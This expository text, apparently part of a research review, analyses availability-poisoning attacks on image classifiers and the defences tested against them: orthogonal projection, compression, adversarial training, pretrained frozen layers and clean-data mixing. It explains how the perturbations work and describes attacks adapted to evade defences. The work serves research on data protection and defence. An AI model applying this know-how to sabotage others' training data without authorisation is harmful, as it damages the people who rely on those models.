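If a network does badly on clean images because it relies on a simple signal, removing that signal from the training images should restore its accuracy. This tests the explanation more directly than examining a trained network does, because the experimenter changes the supposed cause and measures the effect on accuracy. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this with orthogonal projection, which removes from every image the features a linear classifier used to predict its label.

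### How orthogonal projection works

The method has four steps, described here for CIFAR-10.

1. Train a linear classifier on the perturbed images and their labels. This gives a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column of weights per class.
2. Compute the QR decomposition $W=QR$. The ten columns of $Q$ have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span the same directions as the columns of $W$. Without this step, subtracting overlapping weight vectors one by one would remove the wrong amount.
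3. Subtract from each image $x$ its component along these ten directions: $x_r=x-QQ^{\top}x$.
4. Train a new network on the projected images $x_r$ with the original labels.

Since $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix, the classifier from the first step now gives every class the same score:

$$W^{\top}x_r=R^{\top}\left(Q^{\top}x-Q^{\top}QQ^{\top}x\right)=0$$

A two-dimensional example shows how removing the signal can succeed or fail. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, the first for content and the second for the perturbation. Images of class A are at (1, 3) and images of class B are at (−1, −3). With two classes, a linear classifier needs only one weight vector.

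| Weights the classifier learned | Class A after projection | Class B after projection | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Content |
| (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Nothing |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | Perturbation |

All three classifiers separate the two classes perfectly, but only the first gives a useful projection. Projecting with the third makes the data worse, because it removes the content and leaves the perturbation. The method therefore works only if the classifier relies mostly on the perturbation rather than the content. Real images have far more than two dimensions, so they can lose ten and still keep most of their content.

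### Which attacks it disables

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after projection. The table gives, in percent, the network's clean test accuracy and how accurately a linear classifier fits the perturbed images.

| Training images | Linear fit of the images | Accuracy without projection | Accuracy with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.94 | 94.37 | 90.16 |
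| Random noise, class-wise | 100 | 10.03 | 90.37 |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 100 | 14.49 | 89.98 |
| LSP | 100 | 25.75 | 87.99 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 100 | 15.35 | 87.94 |
| Regions-4, class-wise | 100 | 10.32 | 86.87 |
| NTGA | 31.48 | 40.78 | 82.21 |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 100 | 24.56 | 65.17 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise (REM) | 77.21 | 26.86 | 25.83 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 62.40 | 7.96 | 14.74 |
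| AR | 53.97 | 13.77 | 13.03 |

Projection lowers accuracy on clean images from 94.37% to 90.16%, so 90.16% is the fair baseline for poisoned datasets. By that standard, class-wise error-minimizing noise and class-wise random noise have no effect after projection. Removing ten of 3,072 dimensions took the network from chance accuracy to normal learning, which is strong evidence that the signal in those dimensions caused the failure.

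A good control would be to remove ten unrelated directions from the same images, and the AR result comes close to this. The linear classifier trained on AR images learned weights that look like those learned from clean data, so the projection removed some image content and left nearly all the noise, as in the last row of the example. Accuracy stayed at 13%, so removing ten directions does not help unless those directions carry the noise.

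Adversarial poisoning also survives, although a linear classifier can fit its perturbations perfectly. The classifier in the first step has to fit the perturbed images, not the perturbations alone, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the failures to these images no longer being linearly separable. For adversarial poisoning and REM, the learned weights again resemble those from clean data.

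This explanation doesn't fit all of their results. Accuracy recovers to only 65.17% with sample-wise error-minimizing images, which are perfectly separable, but to 82.21% with NTGA images, which have the lowest linear fit in the table. The results fit better with how similar the noise is within each class. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that perturbations of the same class were most alike for NTGA, less so for error-minimizing noise and least for adversarial noise, the same order as the recovered accuracies. Ten directions can hold most of a signal that is nearly the same in every image of a class. With error-minimizing noise, most of each perturbation lies outside the shared pattern, and the network may still find a class signal there. Fitting and projecting a second time would show whether a linear signal remains.

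The AR noise of a single class occupies 372 dimensions, so ten directions could not remove it even if the classifier chose them well.

None of these failures is evidence against the shortcut explanation, because the projection did not remove the signal. For adversarial poisoning, a researcher who has the clean images could run a better test. They could subtract the clean images from the poisoned ones, fit the linear classifier to the resulting perturbations, and project the poisoned images orthogonally to its weights. If accuracy then stayed low, the linearly separable part of the noise would not be the cause.

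### What the projection does to content

On CIFAR-100, the projection removes 100 directions, and accuracy after training on clean images falls from 74.14% to 26.78%. Training on projected images with class-wise random noise gave 51.23%, and with class-wise error-minimizing noise 41.83%, although these images also lost 100 dimensions. The choice of directions must therefore matter more than their number, though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that losing one dimension per class may matter for small images. The linear classifier mostly finds the added patterns in poisoned images, but in clean images it can find only content, so the projection deletes the content that best separates the classes.

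The published algorithm projects only the training images. This may further reduce test accuracy, because clean test images still vary along the directions removed from the training images.

After projection, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 8.11% to 28.44% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise and from 5.93% to 25.24% for adversarial poisoning. Projected clean images gave 26.78%, which is too close to these figures to tell whether leftover noise or lost content limits accuracy.

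A simpler way to delete a class-wise pattern is to subtract the average image of each class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this too, and accuracy was only 13.05% for LSP and 12.62% for the one-pixel shortcut. They attribute the failure to a mismatch with the test images, whose classes are unknown and whose class averages nobody can therefore subtract. The algebra shows how severe the mismatch is. If $\mu_y$ is the average clean image of class $y$ and $\delta_y$ is the added pattern, then

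$$(x+\delta_y)-(\mu_y+\delta_y)=x-\mu_y$$

The attacker's pattern is gone, but the trainer has added a new class-wise pattern, $-\mu_y$. Orthogonal projection avoids this because it applies the same matrix to every image, whatever its label, so it cannot add class information.

### Colour and fine detail

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested simple image compression against twelve attacks and argued that it counters all of them. Each kind of compression discards a known kind of information, so the results indicate where an attack's signal lies. Liu and colleagues ran similar tests in 2026 that included PIL. The table gives ResNet-18's percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from their tests. A lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

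| Training images | Crops and flips only | Grayscale | JPEG, quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45 | 88.84 | 90.99 | 87.87 | 87.67 | 83.90 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.82 | 89.15 | 25.75 | 55.12 | 70.94 | 80.94 |
| LSP | 23.92 | 82.79 | 26.17 | 34.72 | 40.20 | 79.34 |
| NTGA | 30.22 | 70.55 | 41.57 | 63.48 | 67.31 | 74.64 |
| REM | 23.24 | 69.35 | 67.21 | 82.85 | 83.56 | 82.79 |
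| AR | 17.57 | 38.38 | 53.53 | 86.53 | 87.64 | 83.35 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 19.11 | 19.38 | 20.10 | 78.69 | 84.01 | 83.14 |
| PIL | 12.87 | 17.01 | 35.26 | 50.87 | 58.37 | 76.71 |

Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted sum, usually $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. A change of +8, −5 and +3 to the three values (on a scale of 0 to 255) shrinks to −0.2, while the shapes in the photograph remain. Error-minimizing noise loses its entire effect, so the signal the network learned must have been almost purely in colour. Grayscale conversion does nothing to adversarial poisoning, so that signal must be present in brightness.

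Randomly reordering the three colour channels is a gentler test, because it does not measurably lower accuracy on clean images (91.99%). It raised accuracy to 73.04% for LSP and 57.64% for error-minimizing noise. It did not help against AR, where accuracy was 14.25%. Each channel of AR noise has its own filter, and a network can presumably learn to recognize that filter in any channel.

Grayscale is partly effective against AR, and the filters may explain why. If $f_R$, $f_G$ and $f_B$ cancel the noise in the three channels, no single one of them cancels the weighted sum, but applying all three in turn does, because each term's own filter cancels it. Applying three 3 × 3 filters in turn is equivalent to applying one 7 × 7 filter, so the grayscale noise still follows a rule that identifies the class, but a more complicated one. The size of the effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues measured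 38.38%, while Liu, Zhao and Larson report 34.04% in one experiment and 69.37% in another.

JPEG mostly discards fine detail. As *Shield* (2018), a proposal to use JPEG against adversarial examples, explains, the format separates brightness from colour and then reduces the precision of high frequencies the most. It describes each block of 8 × 8 values as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of some step $q$:

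$$\hat c=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

In these experiments, AR and LSP perturbations have the same L2 length, equivalent to a typical change of 4.6 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. If a whole block changes by 4.6, as it can with LSP's uniform squares, only the coarsest pattern changes, and its strength shifts by $8\times4.6\approx37$. Irregular noise like AR's spreads over all 64 patterns and shifts each by about 4.6. At quality 50, the rounding step in JPEG's standard brightness table is 16 for the coarsest pattern and 99 for the finest. LSP's shift is more than two steps and survives, while most of the AR noise rounds away. At quality 10, the coarsest step is 80, so rounding erases LSP's shift in about half of the blocks and exaggerates it in the rest. This rough calculation ignores colour and assumes that LSP's squares line up with JPEG's blocks, but it matches the results, in which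 AR is almost harmless at quality 50 and LSP keeps most of its effect down to quality 30.

At least for LSP, the coarseness of the pattern explains resistance to JPEG better than linear separability does. Liu and colleagues suggest that LSP and PIL resist JPEG because they rely on linear separability, which may be a more fundamental basis for an attack. But a linear classifier also fits adversarial perturbations perfectly, and JPEG at quality 50 brings accuracy under that attack back to 78.69%.

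These tests show where a signal is, but not that the attack depends on its being there. When Liu, Zhao and Larson adapted error-minimizing noise to grayscale, accuracy stayed at 16.60% even after grayscale conversion. The ordinary optimization had put the signal in colour, but the attack can work without colour. Similarly, recovery after JPEG compression does not prove that networks fail because of fine detail, since LSP has little of it. The attacks share no single colour or frequency range, which fits the idea that they work because each provides an easy predictor of the label.

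JPEG compression also alters the photographs, and accuracy after training on clean images is 7.55 points lower at quality 10 than without compression. If a network trained on poisoned images reaches 80% at this setting, its accuracy is therefore close to that of a network trained on clean images with the same compression.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the data as they are and changes the objective. At each step, an algorithm looks for the extra change $\eta_i$, within a radius $\epsilon$, that raises the network's loss on image $i$ the most, and the network trains on the result:

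$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) prove that this objective is an upper bound on the loss for the original images if the attacker's perturbations are no larger than $\epsilon$. The algorithm can choose $\eta_i=-\delta_i$, which turns the poisoned image back into the clean one, so the worst loss within the radius is at least as high as the clean loss. A network with a low worst-case loss therefore also has a low loss on the clean image.

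With a radius of 8/255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues obtained between 84.09% and 87.07% for nine attacks, compared with 87.16% for adversarial training on clean images. These include AR, adversarial poisoning and REM, the three that resisted orthogonal projection. (AR and LSP can exceed 8/255 at some pixels, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but the algorithm can still cancel most of their noise.)

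This recovery is weaker evidence for the shortcut explanation than it looks, because the theorem holds for every perturbation within the radius, whether simple or complicated, and whether an artificial pattern or a real feature of the wrong class. Tao and colleagues illustrate the case of real features with a model much like the earlier one of adversarial poisoning, with one bold feature and many reversed faint ones. The best robust linear classifier in this model uses only the bold feature. Adversarial training can therefore restore accuracy under adversarial poisoning by making the network stop using faint features, including useful ones. This also helps explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data by about seven points.

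The theorem cannot explain why a smaller radius is sometimes enough. Liu and colleagues found that a radius of 2/255 raised accuracy under error-minimizing noise to 87.04%, although the noise can reach 8/255. This is probably because only about 35% of the noise's length belongs to the pattern shared by its class. If that pattern uses all pixels about equally, an opposite change of $0.35\times8/255$, or about 2.8/255, would cancel it, and a change of 2/255 would cancel about 70% of it. Under REM, whose noise comes from an adversarially trained surrogate, accuracy was only 29.01% at 2/255 and 42.84% at 4/255, but recovered to 82.67% at 8/255.

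The extra changes must target what the network uses. When Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with random noise inside the same radius of 8/255, accuracy under DeepConfuse rose only from 15.76% to 17.10%, compared with 82.84% for adversarial training. Random changes to an image's 3,072 values almost cancel when a network adds them up along a pattern. Changing each value by 8/255 against an evenly spread pattern shifts the sum by 1.74, while uniform random noise of the same maximum size typically shifts it by 0.018.

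The one-pixel shortcut is the clear exception, with 11.77% accuracy after adversarial training, because its change far exceeds the 8/255 limit used in that training. How well adversarial training works thus depends on the size of the signal rather than its simplicity. Orthogonal projection easily removes the one-pixel shortcut, which is about as simple as an attack can be.

Wu and colleagues used this difference to build a combined attack that adds error-minimizing noise to the whole image and alters one pixel. They reported ResNet-18 results as clean accuracy in percent.

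| Training method | Clean images | Error-minimizing noise | One-pixel shortcut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 94.01 | 19.58 | 15.56 | 16.67 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 36.26 | 79.70 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial training | 82.72 | 83.02 | 11.08 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.50 | 85.06 | 44.86 | 46.23 |

Strong augmentation disrupts the pixel but much less of the noise, and adversarial training does the reverse. As the shortcut explanation predicts, neutralizing one signal hardly helps when an image contains both, because the network can still use the other. A failed removal may therefore show only that a second shortcut was present. Orthogonal projection had a similar problem with this dataset, raising accuracy from 20.11% to just 39.43%. A linear classifier supplies only one direction per class, which may not be enough to remove two signals.

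Adversarial training can test simplicity more directly if the experimenter knows where the simple feature is. Tao and colleagues ran such a test on images from Shah and colleagues, in which a digit above a photograph predicts the same label as the photograph. Shah and colleagues had tried adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 for all pixels, but the networks still relied on the digit. Tao and colleagues instead allowed changes of up to 1 in the digit half and none in the photograph half, which made the digit an unreliable predictor. ResNet-50 then reached 88.6% accuracy on test images with randomized digits, compared with 48.9% after standard training. Its accuracy on images with matching digits fell from 100% to 89.7% because it now had to recognize the photographs.

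## Other architectures, pretrained weights and partly clean data

Most results so far come from convolutional networks, usually ResNet-18, trained from scratch on data in which every image has a perturbation. A different architecture or pretrained weights may make the perturbation harder to learn relative to the image content. Clean images in the training set make the perturbation less useful for fitting the data. If the shortcut explanation is right, the same perturbations should do less damage under some of these conditions.

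### The same noise in different networks

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained seven architectures on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Six are convolutional, and the seventh is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into small patches and relates them to one another. They computed the optimized noise with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

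| Attack | ResNet-18 | DenseNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | EfficientNet | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, class-wise | 18.45 | 9.96 | 12.53 | 81.98 | 86.89 | 46.61 | 74.47 |
| Regions-4, class-wise | 20.75 | 24.21 | 25.25 | 25.39 | 18.64 | 22.23 | 35.18 |
| Regions-16, class-wise | 15.75 | 24.16 | 12.97 | 19.86 | 16.94 | 19.67 | 25.49 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 26.94 | 28.21 | 32.18 | 22.39 | 23.86 | 21.36 | 40.95 |
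| Adversarial poisoning | 16.84 | 18.02 | 15.31 | 20.34 | 16.21 | 15.38 | 41.70 |
| AR | 11.75 | 14.90 | 9.24 | 12.35 | 13.47 | 15.17 | 19.66 |

Class-wise Gaussian noise, though linearly separable, reduces DenseNet to chance accuracy but leaves EfficientNet at 86.89%. The noise is the same for every network, so no measurement of the noise alone could predict this difference. As with AR noise, simplicity therefore has to mean how easily a particular network learns the noise.

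The table does not show that VGG-19 and EfficientNet are immune to this noise, because all seven networks used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The damage that class-wise Gaussian noise did to ResNet-18 varied enormously with those settings, so a different schedule might have made VGG-19 fail too. With the settings used, the noise probably lowered VGG-19's accuracy by less than ten points, since Liu and colleagues measured 90.61% for this architecture after training on clean data.

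It is also unclear why these particular networks resist. MobileNet and EfficientNet use depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and this may make a pattern of independent values harder to detect. But that wouldn't explain VGG-19, which uses ordinary convolutions. The shortcut explanation suggests that networks will differ, but it can't yet predict which will resist which noise.

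The transformer keeps about 41% accuracy under both optimized attacks, compared with 15% to 32% for the convolutional networks. This may be because noise computed with ResNet-18 works better against other convolutional networks. But the Regions patterns, which are made without a surrogate, also damage the transformer less than the convolutional networks, so part of the resistance probably comes from the transformer itself.

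AR noise still lowers the transformer's accuracy to 19.66%, possibly because of how this network processes images. It splits each image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and applies the same linear map to every patch. Each patch contains four complete 3 × 3 windows per channel, and AR noise satisfies its class's equation in all of them, wherever the patch falls. The linear map can therefore include the filter that cancels the noise. A Gaussian pattern has no such regularity, so the transformer would have to learn what it looks like at each of the 16 offsets from the patch grid that random crops produce.

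An attack can transfer to convolutional networks even if its surrogate doesn't resemble them. PIL's surrogate is only a linear classifier, but when Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five convolutional architectures, accuracy was between 12.77% and 20.32% on CIFAR-10 and never above 2.11% on CIFAR-100. They didn't include a transformer in this test.

### Starting from pretrained weights

People who train on scraped images often start from a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Such a network has good content features before it is trained on any perturbed images, so the shortcut may lose the advantage of being learned first. In the earlier two-feature example, doubling the strength of the content feature would raise clean accuracy from 63% to about 91%.

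Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested several attacks on pretrained ResNet-18 networks. This architecture has four main blocks of layers, with blocks 1 and 2 closest to the image. The researchers froze different blocks so that training could change only the remaining weights. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, in percent.

| Attack | From scratch, nothing frozen | Pretrained, blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Pretrained, block 1 frozen | Pretrained, blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
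|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 95.21 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 55.48 | 64.93 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 29.34 | 67.12 |
| REM | 17.25 | 24.83 | 29.38 | 45.76 |
| AR | 13.91 | 12.41 | 33.61 | 79.27 |

All four attacks lose much of their effect when the first two blocks are frozen, and AR loses the most. But when only the last two blocks are frozen, AR does as much damage as it does to a network trained from scratch, even though every block started with pretrained weights. Good initial features are therefore not enough to protect a network from AR, and freezing the first two blocks works because it stops the early filters from adapting to the noise. Against error-minimizing noise, however, pretrained weights raise accuracy by at least 24 points whichever blocks are frozen.

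The comparison omits a network that starts from pretrained weights and trains all of them, a common way to use such weights, so it can't fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of freezing. The size of AR's recovery is also uncertain. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues froze the first block and the convolution before it, and accuracy under AR was 64.05%, compared with 33.61% in the table for freezing the first block alone. Their definition of a block leaves out that first convolution, so it may have been trainable in the earlier experiment, which would explain the difference of about 30 points.

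Wang and colleagues attribute the recovery to "semantic filtering". They argue that pretrained early layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, while the perturbations lie mostly in finer detail, so these layers filter out most of the noise. They measured the cosine similarity between a network's features for a clean image and for its perturbed version. The similarity stayed above 0.98 in the frozen early blocks but fell with depth in networks trained from scratch.

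A similarity of 0.98 does not show that the frozen layers removed anything. A perturbation of 8/255 is so small compared with the image that the pixels themselves already have a similarity of about 0.998. The relative change in the features is more relevant. It grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch but stayed small in pretrained ones. But a small change can still be a strong signal if later layers can add it up across the image. Some signal clearly gets through, because accuracy with the first two blocks frozen is still 11 to 45 points below the clean result.

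The frequency part of the explanation fits AR, which also loses nearly all its effect under moderate JPEG compression. It fits REM less well, because JPEG at quality 50 restores far more accuracy under REM than under error-minimizing noise, while frozen layers restore less under REM. If REM strengthens edges and shapes already in the photograph, filters trained on photographs would let it pass even if its detail is fine. LSP would be a useful test because its uniform squares are coarse but unrelated to the objects in the image. It should survive frozen layers if frequency is what matters, and fail if resemblance to natural shapes is what matters.

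Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the filtering by pretraining networks with additional classifiers attached to the early layers, which forces those layers to carry information about the class. Giving these classifiers more weight weakened the attacks. Accuracy under error-minimizing noise rose from 66.47% at the lowest weight to 80.57% at the highest, and under AR from 63.88% to 73.12%. This fits their explanation and the head-start explanation equally well, since the additional classifiers also make content easier for the later layers to use.

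In the most informative experiment, the attacker had access to the pretrained weights and computed noise with a pretrained surrogate whose first convolution and first block were frozen. A victim with the same initial weights and its first two blocks frozen then reached 28.19% accuracy, compared with 64.93% under ordinary error-minimizing noise. Frozen layers determine which signals the trainable layers can easily use, and an attacker who knows the filters can find such a signal, so freezing layers does not block shortcuts in general. The noise was much less effective on victims with other pretrained weights, which reached 45% or more.

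Wang and colleagues then designed an attack for unknown weights. It modifies error-minimizing noise by adding a penalty to the surrogate's training, which keeps the correlations between the surrogate's early channels close to those of a frozen reference network on the clean image. The surrogate's early layers therefore stay similar to pretrained ones, and the noise has to work on layers of that kind. On CIFAR-10, a victim pretrained on ImageNet reached 32.96% accuracy under this attack, compared with 50.42% under REM and 65.19% under error-minimizing noise. The attack was still much weaker than on networks trained from scratch, which reached 12.34%.

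### Mixing in clean images

All of these networks trained on data in which every image was perturbed, so they could fit the entire training set using the noise alone. If some images have no noise, the network can't use the shortcut to label them, and it keeps making errors on them until it learns their content.

The two-feature model can include this. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the images contains the shortcut and the rest contain only the content feature. The content margin then grows at the rate

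$$\frac{dc}{dt}=a_c^2\left(\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{c+s}}+\frac{1-\alpha}{1+e^{c}}\right)$$

The first term vanishes once the shortcut margin $s$ is large, but the second does not depend on $s$. In the earlier example, the content margin took 15 units of time to reach 2.6 without a shortcut, and more than 20 billion with a shortcut in every image. If a tenth of the images are clean, it takes at most about 150.

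In experiments, a moderate share of clean images was enough to keep accuracy high. ResNet-18 trained on only the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 90.84% accuracy in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and 88.56% in one by Liu and colleagues. When Sandoval-Segura's group added the other 60% of the images in poisoned form, accuracy was between 86.40% and 88.94%, depending on the attack. The poisoned images reduced accuracy slightly but did not cause the collapse that occurs when every image is perturbed.

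Despite their high clean accuracy, these networks may rely on the noise when it is present and on image content when it is absent. Moving perturbations between images, as in the tests on fully poisoned networks, would show whether they do.

With fewer clean images, the studies differ on whether the poisoned ones help. The next table gives results, again in percent, for CIFAR-10 with 10% clean and 90% poisoned images.

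| Study | Clean tenth alone | With error-minimizing noise | With adversarial poisoning | With LSP | With AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 81.01 | 78.76 | 81.63 | – | 76.13 |
| Yu and colleagues | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 69 to 71 | 70.37 | 80.40 | 74.30 | 79.55 |

AR data seem to lower accuracy by five points in the first study and raise it by nine or more in the last. But the two results for the mixture are only 3.4 points apart, and most of the disagreement comes from the accuracy from training on the clean tenth alone. If this baseline is trained badly, poisoned images will appear to help. Chance also affects the results, since Liu and colleagues report both 74.81% and 76.97% for PIL with the same share of clean images.

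Even in PIL's own experiments, PIL images are poor training data. Adding 45,000 of them to 5,000 clean images helped less than adding another 5,000 clean images would have. Adversarially poisoned images probably help more because the last layer can learn from the clean images how to use the real features in the adversarial noise, much as it did when it was retrained in fully poisoned networks.

A related experiment shows how a few exceptions can lead a network to learn more than a shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer is odd or even. None of 30 networks with two layers and two attention heads learned the full rule when the shortcut was right for half of the training examples, which is no better than guessing, but 23 of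 30 did when it was right for 90%.

Chou and Hoang propose that the network quickly fits the examples that agree with the shortcut, so their gradients almost disappear and the exceptions dominate learning. At the end of training, the average gradient from the exceptions was about 9 to 17 times that from the other examples. A ratio of 9 is weak evidence for this, because the contributions of the two groups cancel when training stalls, and exceptions that make up a tenth of the data must then have an average gradient nine times as large. One-layer, one-head networks had a ratio of 8.8, and none of them learned the rule. The task also differs from an availability attack because its exceptions contradict the shortcut, while clean images merely lack it.

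### Perturbing only some classes

How the clean images are distributed across classes matters as much as their number. Yu and colleagues perturbed every image in one, three or five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and left the other classes clean. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images, in percent.

| Perturbed classes | LSP: clean classes | LSP: perturbed classes | Error-minimizing noise: clean classes | Error-minimizing noise: perturbed classes |
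|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 2.7 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 0.6 | 93.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 93.2 | 2.9 | 93.8 | 3.1 |

With LSP applied to five of the ten classes, accuracy over all ten is about 48%. When Yu and colleagues instead applied LSP to a random half of the dataset, accuracy was 92.9%. About 25,000 images are perturbed in both cases, so the amount of damaged data alone does not explain the difference. The shortcut explanation predicts it, because perturbing a random half leaves every class with clean examples that the shortcut cannot fit, while perturbing five whole classes leaves those classes with none.

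Accuracy on the perturbed classes is also well below chance, which is 10%. Suppose only birds carry noise. A network can then learn that noise means "bird" and that no noise means one of the other nine classes. A clean test image of a bird has no noise, so the network rules out the correct answer whatever else the image shows. Accuracy can therefore fall below chance even if the noise contains no misleading features, whereas such features are necessary when every class is perturbed.

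When someone protects photographs of their own face, those photographs may make up an entire class in the training data. Perturbing all of them would then be effective, as the earlier face-recognition results suggest. But if the trainer also has some old, unperturbed photographs of that person, training on them would push the network to learn the face itself.

### Whether poisoned images interfere with clean ones

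Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why poisoned images should neither help nor harm the learning of clean ones. Let $L_c$ be the average loss on the clean training images, $L_u$ the average loss on the perturbed ones, and $\alpha$ the perturbed share. The total loss is $\alpha L_u+(1-\alpha)L_c$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta\left[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\right]$$

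For a small step, the clean loss changes by its own gradient times this change in the weights:

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1})-L_c(\theta_t)\approx-\eta\left[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2\right]$$

Liu and colleagues assume that the clean and perturbed gradients are orthogonal (at right angles) throughout training. The first product is then zero and leaves

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1})-L_c(\theta_t)\approx-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

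The clean loss falls as if the network had trained only on clean images with a learning rate reduced by the factor $1-\alpha$.

Their theorem states this as an exact equation, but it holds only to first order in $\eta$, as the derivation in their appendix acknowledges. The next term in the expansion includes

$$\tfrac12\eta^2\alpha^2\,\nabla L_u^{\top}H\,\nabla L_u$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. Orthogonality does not remove this term. It can raise the clean loss if the perturbed images push the weights in a direction where that loss curves upward. Their experiments start with a learning rate of 0.1, which is not obviously small enough to ignore it.

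The result also covers only one step. The perturbed images still change the weights, so the next clean gradient is computed at different weights than it would be in clean training. After thousands of steps, the two networks' weights may be far apart. And since $L_c$ is a training loss, a network could reduce it just as fast and still do worse on test images.

The evidence for orthogonality is also weak. It comes from gradients that Liu and colleagues compared during training on fully perturbed data. By the tenth epoch, the cosine similarity was between −0.10 and 0.01 for all eight attacks. But it was between 0.62 and 0.73 before training began, and for adversarial poisoning, SEP and AR it was almost exactly 1 in the first two epochs. The late values may also be weak evidence about interference, because once a network fits the perturbed images, their gradients are tiny and may point in nearly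 random directions, which would also give a similarity close to zero.

When the gradients align, the first product is positive and perturbed images help the network learn from clean ones. Attacks with a longer aligned phase should therefore do less harm when perturbed and clean images are mixed. The next table compares the average gradient similarity over the first four epochs with clean accuracy when 90% of the training images are perturbed.

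| Attack | Average gradient similarity, epochs 1 to 4 | Clean accuracy with 90% perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.99 | 79.55 |
| SEP | 0.90 | 82.47 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 0.75 | 80.40 |
| NTGA | 0.56 | 71.49 |
| REM | 0.43 | 74.86 |
| PIL | 0.25 | 76.97 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 0.06 | 70.37 |
| LSP | 0.04 | 74.30 |

The three attacks with the highest similarity also leave the highest accuracy, although the other five follow no clear order. The similarities were measured on networks trained without clean images, so they may differ when the training data mixes clean and poisoned images. Still, the table suggests that early alignment has a real effect, which the theorem's assumption leaves out.

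The clearest evidence of harm comes from training sets with a smaller share of clean images. With 5% clean images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 74.97% accuracy after training on the clean images alone and 62.69% after adding AR data. (Their text gives the drop as about 9%, but the figures in their table differ by 12.3 points.) The standard deviation over four networks was 5.58 points, so the drop is more than four times the standard error of the mean. If the perturbed images had no effect, accuracy should have stayed near 75%.

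Dilution may account for part of the drop. Only about six images in a batch of 128 are clean, so the clean gradient is much noisier than in training on clean images alone. But adversarial poisoning dilutes the clean images just as much, and accuracy with it was 76.48%. AR noise must therefore lower accuracy beyond the effect of dilution in this experiment, although AR data seemed to help in the tests by Liu and colleagues with 10% clean images. Training both mixtures and both clean baselines with the same settings and several random seeds would show whether AR data goes from hurting to helping as the clean share rises from 5% to 10%.
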